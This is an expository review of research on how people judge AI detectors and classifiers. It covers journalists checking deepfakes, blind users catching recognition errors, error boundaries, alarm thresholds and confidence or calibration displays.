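Journalists have to decide whether a video is genuine, often before a deadline. In *Dungeons & Deepfakes* (2024), Andrea Hickerson, Saniat Javid Sohrawardi and colleagues put 24 US journalists through breaking-news scenarios modelled on the game Dungeons & Dragons. The journalists chose how to check each video and whether to publish it. They could use DeFake, a deepfake detector the researchers had built for journalists.

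According to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists*, the journalists did most of their checking without the detector. They relied first on traditional methods, such as calling established sources, and might turn to the detector when they got stuck or ran short of time. They checked more thoroughly when a video could have a large social or political impact.

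A few journalists relied too much on the detector, especially when its result matched their first impression. *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review guide, adds that this also happened when other checks were inconclusive. When the result matches a first impression, a journalist may count the same evidence twice, because whatever made the video look fake may also have influenced the detector. When other checks are inconclusive, only the detector's result changes the odds that the video is fake, but the lack of other evidence doesn't make that result more reliable.

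Journalists may also tend to use the detector on the videos it handles worst. Sohrawardi said that poor lighting and heavy compression can reduce accuracy. A dark, blurry clip from an unknown account is also hard to check by traditional means, so a journalist might turn to a detector for help.

When the detector contradicted their other checks, journalists often became less certain. Some also began to suspect other characters in the scenario or to doubt steps they had already taken. Some extra doubt is reasonable. If the odds of a fake are 1 to 9 based on a journalist's sources, a "fake" result with a likelihood ratio of 9 makes the odds even. A possible fake can also be a good reason to ask whether a source is honest. But it would be a mistake to treat the new suspicion as separate support for the detector's result, because the result caused it.

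Sohrawardi later repeated the exercise with journalists in Bangladesh. Across the two countries, time pressure, the importance of the story and explicit suspicions about a video shaped how journalists used the detector. Journalists commonly showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's result too readily, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The role-play shows how these errors arise, but not how often they occur in real newsrooms, where journalists can consult colleagues and face real consequences.

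#### What "fake" and "real" are worth

The two possible results of a detector can differ greatly in strength. Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, tested six free tools on still images. Three are classifiers that return "real" or "fake" with a percentage. The other three are forensic tools that highlight traces of possible editing, which a professional investigator then interpreted. The likelihood ratios below follow from their results:

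| Tool | Fakes caught | Genuine images cleared | "Fake" multiplies the odds of a fake by | "Real" multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceOnLive (classifier) | 63 of 90 | 55 of 60 | 8.4 | 0.33 |
| DecopyAI (classifier) | 43 of 90 | 56 of 60 | 7.2 | 0.56 |
| Bitmind (classifier) | 47 of 90 | 55 of 60 | 6.3 | 0.52 |
| Forensically (forensic) | 52 of 63 | 26 of 37 | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| FotoForensics (forensic) | 53 of 63 | 21 of 37 | 1.9 | 0.28 |
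| InVID & WeVerify (forensic) | 55 of 63 | 14 of 37 | 1.4 | 0.34 |

A "fake" result from the classifiers is fairly strong evidence, but a "real" result is weak. If a journalist is undecided about an image and DecopyAI returns "real", there is a 36% chance that the image is fake. A "fake" result from the forensic tools is very weak evidence, because they so often led the investigator to suspect genuine photos. The two groups of tools were tested on different images, so the table is better for comparing the two results of one tool than for ranking all six.

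How often a "fake" result is correct also depends on what share of the images checked are fake. Fakes made up 60% of the test images, and about nine in ten of the classifiers' "fake" results were correct. If only 5% of the images a newsroom checks were fake, a "fake" result from FaceOnLive would be correct about 31% of the time, even with the same error rates.

Several classifiers can also make the same mistake. All three classifiers missed all ten images from HeyGen, a commercial service that generates avatars. If their misses had been independent, all three would have missed about 7 of the 90 fakes, but they missed at least these 10. A journalist who got three results of "real" for a HeyGen image might wrongly feel very sure that it was real.

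Agreement between a person and a tool can be weaker evidence than it looks. An investigator who judged the classifiers' 150 test images by eye got 94% right. When the investigator and a classifier agreed, they were right 97% of the time, which Rettinger and colleagues consider a strong signal. But most of that accuracy came from the investigator, who was right in 83% to 89% of the cases where the two disagreed. These figures come from one experienced person, and a journalist with less practice could not count on 97%.

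#### Results that are hard to interpret

The percentages don't solve the problem, partly because they measure different things. DecopyAI and FaceOnLive give the estimated probability that an image is fake. Bitmind gives the confidence in its answer, so 95% may mean high confidence that the image is real. Rettinger and colleagues also found that the scores could stay high even when a classifier missed a fake.

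With other tools, it is unclear what the percentage refers to. CJR gives the example of a photo rated "70 percent human" and "30 percent artificial". These figures don't show which parts of the photo someone altered or whether the changes affect its meaning. A reporter might decide that a photo is fake when someone has only corrected its colours with AI software.

A detector's category may not answer the journalist's question. In *TRIED*, a 2026 paper from the human rights organisation WITNESS, anlen and Wojciak note that an AI-generated voice-over doesn't make a video's message false. A correct result of "AI-generated" can therefore be weak evidence that anyone meant to deceive.

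The paper draws on interviews and on cases from 2023 to 2025 in which forensic experts helped fact-checkers. Fact-checkers often said they found confidence scores hard to interpret. In a case from Mexico, journalists ran an original photo and a deepfake through several public detectors and got conflicting results, and one detector labelled the original manipulated. In other tests, cropping a fake image or lowering its resolution changed a detector's answer from "fake" to "real". Error rates from clean test images may therefore not apply to a file that has passed through several messaging apps.

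Other evidence can sometimes settle a disagreement between detectors. In one case, experts and fact-checkers traced related accounts, looked for images in a similar style and used further image-analysis tools, and concluded that the image was authentic. This worked because the accounts linked to an image are a different kind of evidence from its pixels.

Recordings of supposedly private conversations often give fact-checkers less to investigate. anlen and Wojciak say that methods such as reverse image search don't help with a fabricated phone call, so fact-checkers may have to rely mainly on a detector. CJR describes how a recording of a school principal apparently making racist and antisemitic remarks spread near Baltimore in January 2024. The principal denied making them. The police called on two forensic experts and FBI consultants to establish the recording's origins, and it later emerged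 that an employee had made it with AI voice cloning.

A detector's result would have been weak evidence for the reporters on that story. CJR cites a 2023 review that found audio detectors become much less accurate on recordings unlike their training data. Several local outlets reported that nobody had verified the clip, but many journalists still interviewed parents about it, which spread the allegation further.

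## Noticing when the system is wrong

A user can catch a detector's error in two ways. They can check the case, as a nurse does by looking into the room when a bed-exit alarm sounds. Or they can distrust the result because they know the detector often gets that kind of case wrong, even if they don't know the right answer.

A bare category doesn't help users notice errors or learn when to expect them, because it shows neither the system's reasons nor its limits. This hardly matters when users can judge the input themselves, as when a photo of a cat is labelled "dog". But a teacher who can't tell AI writing from human writing can't check a detector's label by reading the essay. The teacher will also struggle to learn which kinds of essay the detector gets wrong, because that requires noticing its errors.

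### Labels for things the user cannot see

Blind people who use object-recognition apps often face this problem, because the app speaks a label and they can't look at the object to check it. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) gave such an app to 12 blind and low-vision people in their homes. Participants went through 15 grocery items twice, photographing each one, in a different order the second time. If the app said "Don't know", they took more photos until it named something. They then judged whether the label was right and said how sure they were.

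The app was right 76% of the time, and participants caught about half of its errors. On average, about one in seven of the labels they accepted was wrong. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether a label was correct, since they felt certain or very certain in 90% of the cases where they accepted a correct label and in 84% of those where they accepted a wrong one.

Participants caught errors mostly when the label conflicted with something they could feel or hear. A carton of broth sounds and moves differently from diced tomatoes, but a can of Coke feels the same as a can of Diet Coke. The items included one apricot and one mango sparkling water, and one participant noticed a mistake only when the app gave both cans the same flavour.

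Participants decided faster in the second round, but they caught no more errors (46%, compared with 51% in the first). They got no feedback on which labels had been wrong, so they had little to learn from. Eight of the 12 still disagreed that errors were hard to identify, but they could not take into account the errors they had missed.

More recent apps describe a whole photo and answer questions about it. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 20 experienced blind and low-vision users tried one for two weeks. Its descriptions scored 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but 22% of its answers to follow-up questions were wrong. For questions about text and graphics, 35% of the answers contained made-up details. These errors were subtle, such as a dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg, which users can't check by touch.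 Users still rated the app as trustworthy, with an average of 3.76 out of 5. It ran on GPT-4o, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but a wrong dose would be just as hard to notice.

Blind users have found other ways to check. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six of them for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*. One scans the barcode on a can, then checks whether the AI's description matches. Another takes three or four photos from different angles and believes a label that comes up three times. For medication labels and other important cases, participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several AI tools.

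Scanning the barcode is a better check than taking three photos because it doesn't depend on how the app interprets the can's appearance. The photos all go through the same model, which can make the same mistake three times. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) proposes showing users where descriptions from several sources differ. This can expose an error that one model makes, but not one that all the models share. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that blind users have many ways to check for errors, but that errors remain hard to detect without sight.

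### The error boundary

To know which results to distrust, a user needs some idea of the system's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define it as a function f that takes an input x and the system's output h(x):

f(x, h(x)) = T if the output is right, and F if it is wrong.

A system's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong. This differs from the threshold, which separates flagged cases from the rest whether or not the flags are correct. Users have their own mental model of the error boundary, based on the features of a case that they can see, and it determines when they trust the system. Where that mental model differs from the actual boundary, users either accept a wrong result or reject a right one.

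Suppose a detector is wrong about 100 of 1,000 essays. If those 100 are exactly the essays under 400 words, a teacher who knows this can set them aside and rely on the other 900 results. If 200 essays are short and 80 of the errors are among them, setting the short ones aside raises the accuracy of the remaining results from 90% to 97.5%. If the errors are scattered at random, the teacher has no pattern to learn, and each result has a 90% chance of being right. The detector is equally accurate in all three cases, but it is much more useful in the first.

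Bansal and colleagues argue that a system's error boundary is easier to learn if it is simple and consistent and the cases have few features. Simpler boundaries and fewer features leave fewer possible rules to consider. If objects have three features with two values each, there are 12 rules of the form "small and circle", and 66 ways to pair two such rules. With five features, there are 40 rules and 780 pairs. If the system is consistent, one clear failure can rule out many possible rules. A single result shows much less if the system sometimes gets the same kind of case right and sometimes wrong.

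A detector's errors can follow a pattern that is clear to the developer but look random to the user. If an AI-text detector misclassified every human essay with low perplexity, a developer could describe the weakness in one sentence. A teacher can't see perplexity, so the same errors would seem to have no pattern.

#### Learning where Marvin fails

To test these ideas, Bansal and colleagues paid online workers to inspect objects on a simulated assembly line. An AI called Marvin said whether each object was defective. Workers could accept its answer or press a button to compute the right one. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one and got nothing for computing. If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays on average when

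4p − 16(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p has to be above 80%.

The researchers decided at random which objects were defective, so workers couldn't judge an object by looking at it. They could do well only by learning where Marvin failed. One worker had a Marvin that was wrong about all small circles. After a costly mistake, the worker stopped trusting it on small red circles, but still trusted it on small blue ones and lost money again. The worker realised only after about 45 rounds that the colour didn't matter.

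Workers came closer to the best possible choices over time. They earned more when one rule described Marvin's errors than when two were needed, and generally earned less when the objects had more features. They also coped with some inconsistency in Marvin's errors. The share of workers making the best choice rose towards 100% when Marvin erred on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on no others, but stayed close to 50% when it erred on 85% of those objects and 15% of the others.

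The payments may explain part of that last result. Accepting Marvin's answer outside the rule earned 4 cents if Marvin never erred there, but only 4 × 0.85 − 16 × 0.15 = 1 cent on average if it erred 15% of the time, so workers had much less to gain from learning the boundary in the second case. The researchers also left out the quarter of workers who scored lowest, which may make learning look easier than it is. Workers received feedback after every decision, which few users of a real detector get.

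Users who know a system's weakness can sometimes avoid triggering it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers made an AI stop attacking in certain situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood this rule could lure the enemy elsewhere. A teacher who knows that a detector fails on short texts could ask for a longer one. The paper concludes that a simpler, more consistent AI may serve a team better than a more capable one whose behaviour is hard to predict.

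In July 2026, *Navigating AI Errors* noted that few studies had compared how different patterns of AI errors affect people's understanding of a system.

### Which errors users think an assistant makes

In the online game Stall Catchers, volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 58 players a simulated assistant that pointed to "Flowing" or "Stalled" but gave no score or reasons. Players first worked alone. They then judged 40 videos with the assistant, seeing the right answer after each one, and another 40 without seeing the answers.

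The assistant was right 75% of the time for everyone, but it came in three versions that made different errors. Afterwards, the researchers asked players which kind of vessel it got wrong more often:

| Version | Errors per 40 videos (stalled / flowing) | Players who thought it erred more on stalled | Equally on both | More on flowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 / 5 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Misses many stalls | 9 / 1 | 4 | 11 | 2 |
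| Reports many false stalls | 1 / 9 | 1 | 10 | 5 |

Most players thought that the assistant made both kinds of error equally often, whichever version they had. Of the 33 who answered about one of the two versions that made one kind more often, only nine picked the right kind. When asked whether they understood well how the assistant decided, 72% disagreed or were unsure. The same share did not know, or were unsure, what types of errors it made.

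In the round with feedback, nine of a lopsided assistant's ten errors involved the same kind of vessel. If both kinds of error were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. A player who counted the errors of each kind would have had good reason to suspect a pattern, but players were concentrating on the videos and nobody had asked them to count.

Feedback did affect players' overall opinion of the assistant. They rated its performance 2.45 out of 5 after the round with answers and 3.32 after the round without them, although its accuracy was the same in both, probably because they couldn't see many of its errors without the answers. Their ratings of their own performance hardly changed.

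Players still caught errors by looking at the videos. Working alone, they recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones, so they were better able to reject a false "stalled" than a false "flowing". In the final round, players accepted about a third of the wrong recommendations from the version that reported many false stalls, and about half of those from the version that missed many stalls. Few players knew what kind of errors their assistant made, so this difference came mostly from checking the videos.

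Skill mattered for the same reason. The nine best players accepted about a fifth of the wrong recommendations, while the weakest accepted almost two-thirds. Intermediate players improved from 70% to 80% with the assistant that reported many false stalls, but did not improve significantly with the other assistants. An organisation setting a detector's threshold could therefore consider which errors its users can catch, as well as how harmful each error is. This would not help a teacher who can recognise neither kind of error. The groups in the study were also small.

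### First impressions and silent updates

Yang and colleagues' theory holds that people expect a system to decide as they would. If so, someone who recognises every picture will foresee none of an image classifier's errors.

Users' first experiences with a system can lead them to trust it too much or too little. *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with a tool that recognises actions and objects in cooking videos. Participants used the tool to check whether cooks were following a list of kitchen policies. Some started with policies that the tool handled well, and others with policies that it handled badly.

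People who saw the tool's strengths first relied on it too much and made significantly more errors, but they had a more accurate idea of what it could do. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors because they relied more on themselves, but they underestimated the tool. Nourani and colleagues also cite research in which early errors reduced people's reliance on a system, while later errors reduced it only temporarily.

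With a real detector, the order in which correct and wrong flags appear is mostly luck. Suppose half of a detector's flags are correct, and teachers manage to find out whether their first two were. One teacher in four would find both correct and one in four would find both wrong, so these two groups could form opposite opinions of the same detector.

When a developer updates a system, what a user has learned about its weaknesses can become outdated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) examines how to update a system so that what users have learned about it still holds. Bansal and colleagues measure this compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They report that a more accurate update can make a human-AI team perform worse if it is not compatible.

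Suppose a detector gets 200 of 1,000 essays wrong, all of them short, and the teacher has learned to check every short essay by other means. An update then cuts the errors to 100, raising accuracy from 80% to 90%, but the remaining errors are all on long essays. The teacher, who used to catch every error, now accepts 100 wrong results and spends time checking short essays that no longer need it. The new version gets 700 of the 800 essays that the old one got right, a compatibility of 87.5%.

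Users may not notice when the model behind a system changes. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) studied people who used face recognition to identify historical photos. In an online experiment, each participant searched for matches to eight photos while the researchers switched at random between a 2017 model and a 2021 model without telling them. In a two-week diary study, ten regular users of a website for identifying Civil War photos could switch between an old and a new model themselves.

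The studies found that people had difficulty noticing when the model changed, that the changes affected their behaviour and performance, and that users formed different folk theories about the changes. These users saw a list of matching faces, which gave them some clues, such as the number of results and how similar the faces looked. Users who see only a label such as "AI-generated" don't have these clues, because the label looks the same before and after an update.

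### Errors blamed on the wrong cause

Users who notice that something is wrong may still excuse the system, as users of the random emotion meter did when it moved wrongly. The blind users whom Sakib and colleagues interviewed often blamed themselves for an app's mistakes. One described the problem as "garbage in, garbage out" and mentioned bad lighting and holding the phone too close or too far away.

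Blaming the photo is often sensible, since poor photos do cause errors. But a user who can't see the photo can't tell whether the photo or the model caused the error. Taking another photo will help if the first one was poor, but if the model can't distinguish two similar cans, better lighting may change nothing, and the user will keep trying to fix a problem they didn't cause.

Ahmed, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the Intelligibility of a Computer Vision System for Blind Users*, found wrong corrections of this kind among users of a headset that locates people and says their names. Thirteen young blind people used it to find a recruiter at a staged careers event. Six had learned only what each sound meant. The other seven had also heard how the headset worked, including that it can identify a person only when their eyes, ears and nose are visible to it.

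One person in the group of six thought that a foot, an arm or hair might be enough for the headset to identify someone. Another had to advise a seated user whose headset wasn't naming a person standing an arm's length away. The right advice was to look up at the person's face, but this participant suggested that the user start with their back to the person and turn around until the headset made a knocking sound.

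The two groups also searched differently. Five of the six people with basic instructions walked around, which could cause them to miss announcements. Five of the seven with fuller instructions stood still and turned their heads from side to side, which suited the cameras better. This did not make them significantly faster at finding the recruiter, though the task was short and the groups were small.

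Correcting for the wrong cause can also make the error more likely. Suppose a teacher believes that a detector falsely flagged a student's essay because it was too polished, and advises the student to use simpler words. Simpler wording tended to increase the risk of a false alarm in the detectors that Liang and colleagues tested in 2023. If the detector flags the next essay too, the teacher may treat this as evidence against the student, even though the teacher's advice could have caused it.

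### What users find when asked to look

People can find patterns in a system's errors under better conditions. In *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing*, Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues (2024) asked 22 people to test Morphcast, a commercial program that infers emotions from faces. Over about a week, participants photographed themselves in everyday situations, usually around ten times. Each time, they wrote down how they felt, then saw the program's result and rated its accuracy. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed them about their entries.

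Several participants found that the program kept making the same mistake about them. One got "neutral" regardless of how he felt. Others repeatedly got "sad" or "disgust" when they felt neither. Participants also suggested that conditions such as dim light and glasses made the results worse, and earlier research had found that both cause errors in such programs. Some suspected that the program worked less well for people of their race or for people with beards.

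These users did better than the Stall Catchers players for several probable reasons. They knew the right answer because they were judging their own feelings. They recorded it before seeing the result, so it was harder to change their answer to match. They also had to rate every result and later saw their entries together, which made repeated errors easier to spot. A teacher could copy part of this method by recording an opinion of each essay before running the detector, and later noting what they learned from the drafts or a conversation.

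Finding a pattern is easier than explaining it. Participants guessed at causes, and some of their guesses conflicted. Two people thought that glasses made the results less accurate, while another found that sunglasses made no difference. The researchers did not test these explanations. They told participants about the risks of emotion recognition beforehand, which may have encouraged participants to look for faults.

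Some participants explained the pattern away after finding it. One woman often got "sad" when she didn't feel sad, and decided this was "not really an error with the AI" because her resting face must look sad. She may have been right about her face, but the program was supposed to report her emotion. Another participant who kept getting "sad" said it made her "doubt myself a little bit".

Each of them saw only her own results, so she could not have told a fault in the program from a peculiarity of her face. A third participant also reported that the program misclassified her neutral face as sad. If the three had compared results, they might have suspected that the program tends to classify neutral faces as sad. A teacher with one puzzling flag has the same problem and could learn more by pooling records with colleagues who have checked their own flags.

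## Showing scores or graded levels

The simplest remedy for a bare category is to show the detector's score or a few levels, such as "possible" and "likely". In the example of the 1,000 essays, the teacher learned more from score bands than from a flag. But people don't necessarily make better decisions when they have more information. Much of the research on this question concerns alarms.

### Why people ignore alarms

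People can follow an alarm system in two ways. Compliance means acting when there is an alarm, and reliance means not acting when there is none. A teacher who asks for drafts after every flag complies with the detector, and one who never questions an unflagged essay relies on it. In theory, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance, though in some experiments false alarms reduced both.

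Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant. A control system showed a green or red light for each container, and the students decided whether to rework the container while doing mental arithmetic. They could not check whether the light was correct. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the red lights were correct. The students first practised with feedback, and then the researchers told them how often the system was right.

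By the second round, students whose alarms were right 10% of the time acted on about 16% of them. Students whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time acted on almost all of them. In the three groups whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 acted on some and ignored others, and three acted on almost every alarm.

Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, but ignoring such alarms can be sensible. If 30% of alarms are correct and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, a student who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time. A student who acts on a random 30% of them, to match their reliability, is right only 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time. Ignoring alarms also left students more time for the arithmetic. Acting on every alarm becomes better than ignoring them all if a miss is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3,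 times as bad as a false alarm.

In a second experiment, students could take some time to check an alarm against other data. With this option they ignored far fewer alarms, even when checking took more effort, although an additional task affected the result. A teacher can usually check a flag too, by asking for drafts, so frequent false alarms need not make a detector useless. They still take time to check and put innocent students under suspicion.

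### Adding a warning level

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed alarms with more than one level of alert. The usual version keeps the low threshold of an ordinary alarm and adds a higher one. A score between the two thresholds triggers a warning, and a score above the higher one triggers an alarm. This is meant to let users act on the alerts that are mostly right and spend less effort on the rest.

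The 2014 experiment by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested this on 44 students in the same simulated plant. All three systems gave 68 alerts per 100 containers, but they divided them differently:

| System | Alert | Number | Correct | Students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | Alarm | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Alarm and warning | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
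| | Warning | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Alarm and two warnings | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Stronger warning | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Weaker warning | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students with the graded systems didn't act on more alerts, but they were better at choosing which ones to act on. They could not tell correct alerts from false ones at the same level, so the table gives a rough estimate of their errors in response to alerts. Students with only an alarm would have reworked about 22 containers needlessly and missed 13 faulty ones. With one warning level, the figures would be 11 and 12, and with two levels 9 and 9.

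Each added level significantly reduced the number of wrong decisions. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, and misses did not change significantly. But Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that students with two warning levels treated the weaker warning like a green light and acted on most of the other alerts. The students might have done just as well with a single alarm and a stricter threshold.

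### One stricter threshold

The same three researchers tested that possibility with 60 students and published the results in 2020. They compared four systems that were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones. In each, the average scores of the two kinds of container were 1.7 standard deviations apart, and 30% of the containers were faulty. Three systems had the same thresholds as in the earlier experiment. The fourth gave a single alarm, and its threshold was the one that separated the weaker warning from the stronger one in the graded design. Its alarms were right 69% of the time.

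Students again practised on 100 containers with feedback and then learned how often each kind of signal had been correct. In the main round they had six seconds per container, no feedback and no way to check. They also had to calculate and send orders for chemicals. They lost two points for each needless repair or missed fault.

The researchers then ranked the 59 students with complete data. In the results below, a low average rank in the first column means few missed faults, and a high average rank in the second means the student and the system together separated faulty containers from sound ones well.

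| System | Misses (average rank) | Joint performance (average rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm only, low threshold | 34.7 | 13.7 |
| Alarm and warning | 39.9 | 23.0 |
| Alarm and two warnings | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| Alarm only, stricter threshold | 14.0 | 51.6 |

The system with one stricter threshold did significantly better than each of the others on both measures. Two warning levels improved joint performance compared with the low-threshold alarm, but one warning level did not improve it significantly. The differences in needless repairs were not quite statistically significant.

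As expected, the system with the stricter threshold missed more faults on its own. It gave no alarm for about 7 of the 30 faulty containers, compared with about one for the other systems. But students followed it. They all made the same number of errors, as they would if they acted on every alarm and never on a green light. Most students with the low-threshold alarm acted on some alarms and ignored others, so they missed faults the system had found.

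This result does not contradict the point that a score carries at least as much information as a category. With equal penalties, the best policy is to act on any alert that is right more than half the time. The figures for the alerts show how many errors per 100 containers a student would make with that policy:

| System | Best policy | Needless repairs | Misses | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
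| Alarm only, low threshold | Ignore every alarm | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Alarm and warning | Act on alarms only | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| Alarm and two warnings | Act on alarms and stronger warnings | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| Alarm only, stricter threshold | Act on every alarm | 11 | 7 | 18 |

So the extra levels could not have led to fewer errors than one well-placed threshold. They only gave students more ways to depart from the best policy, for example by acting on a quarter of the warnings. More levels did better in the 2014 experiment partly because it compared them only with a badly placed single threshold.

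Extra levels are more useful when users can respond in more than two ways. The students could only repair a container or let it pass. A teacher can ignore a result, ask for drafts or open a misconduct case, and each response requires a different degree of suspicion. Levels also help when users weigh errors differently, since one threshold cannot suit them all.

The researchers did not recommend stricter thresholds everywhere. They doubted that designers who could be held responsible for missed critical events would build a system that misses more of them, and suggested two warning levels as a compromise. In medicine, where a condition often develops over time, a stricter threshold might only delay the alarm. Each group had about 15 students, and 30% of containers were faulty, a much higher rate than in most settings where real alarms are used.

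### Showing how confident the system is

Levels can also express confidence in a piece of advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each mission, with advice that was right 75% of the time. About half of the students saw the advice labelled "somewhat confident" or "highly confident". The labels did not improve decisions overall. When the label was "somewhat confident", students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice.

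The paper also describes earlier research with mixed results. Pilots who saw an updated confidence display for a system that advised on in-flight icing were less likely to follow it blindly, but many rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct. In experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, people used an aid to judge whether a picture had more blue or orange dots. The aid expressed its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39:1 or as a percentage. The format made no difference, and none of the three improved how people used the aid.

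Low and high confidence scores may also affect users unequally. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, a low confidence score reduced participants' trust compared with no score, while a high one made no significant difference. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer.

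#### Probabilities and explanations compared

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) directly compared probabilities with explanations, though on reasoning puzzles rather than detection tasks. In the first comparison, participants had to pick the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options. Four groups of 20 saw an AI's answer, either alone or with a probability for each option, a language model's explanation or a map of the image regions that influenced the answer. A fifth group had no AI. Each participant attempted ten puzzles, and the AI was wrong on four of them.

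Participants shown probabilities replaced 37.5% of the AI's wrong answers with the right one (30 of 80), compared with 16.2% (13 of 80) for those shown language-model explanations. The differences in this rate between the four AI groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). These groups also did not differ significantly in accuracy, which ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%, compared with 24.6% for people without AI.

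The groups also differed in more than the display. The probabilities came from a neural network built for such puzzles, and the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers picked each group's puzzles so that its model got six right and four wrong. The groups may therefore have seen different puzzles.

The order reversed on logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, where ChatGPT-5 produced all the AI's answers, probabilities and explanations. Recovery was 47.5% with explanations and 35.0% with probabilities. Overall accuracy was 72.5% with explanations, significantly higher than the 47.0% with probabilities or the 48.5% with the answer alone. The paper gives identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, so one set may be a copying error.

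Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems better than visual problems. The numbers were less useful on the LSAT questions, because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. On the shape puzzles, the network tended to spread its probabilities over several options, which could alert users to a doubtful case.

These results don't transfer directly to a detector with two categories. To recover from an error in the puzzles, participants had to solve the problem themselves, whereas a teacher who rejects a false "AI-generated" label has already reached the right answer. But an essay may not show who wrote it, while a puzzle contains everything needed to solve it.

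The puzzle probabilities did contain information that people failed to use. The researchers took the responses of the group that saw the probabilities and replaced a participant's answer with the AI's whenever the AI's top probability exceeded its second by more than 10 percentage points. This would have raised the group's accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people checking facts with AI gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and had people decide the rest. Showing those people the AI's prediction added almost no benefit. A school could use a detector's scores to choose which essays deserve a closer look, though it could hardly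 let the detector decide misconduct cases alone.

### Whether the numbers are right

A score is calibrated if, among cases given a probability of 70%, about 70% turn out positive. Cohen and colleagues showed uncalibrated probabilities. If a system shows 95% when it is right 70% of the time, its scores can mislead users more than a bare category would.

Still, better calibration may not change what people do. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed 150 people rain forecasts and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people decided whether to approve loans after seeing a predicted chance of repayment. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the outcome after each. Some saw a neural network's raw probabilities, and others saw calibrated ones.

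Calibration cut the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. Yet people's decisions followed the calibrated numbers about as closely as the raw ones. One reason may be that the raw numbers were already fairly close to the actual frequencies, so most people would have made similar choices with either.

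The researchers also tried to correct for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a theory of decisions under risk by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A common formula for the perceived probability is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.71, the value the researchers used, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. The corrected display therefore exaggerates, showing about 90% to make a user feel that the chance is 79%.

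In both tasks, decisions followed the predictions most closely when the researchers applied this correction to calibrated probabilities. The advantage was significant over every other version except corrected but uncalibrated numbers in the loan task. Reported trust hardly differed between these versions, so asking users whether they trust a system may not reveal how they use it.

The study measured how closely people followed the prediction, but not whether they made good decisions. The corrected display also shows a deliberately wrong number, so a teacher who combined the score with other evidence would start from odds of 9 to 1 instead of about 4 to 1.

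Users often fail to notice bad calibration. In an experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of people with an overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with an underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. People misused the overconfident AI's advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for a well-calibrated AI.

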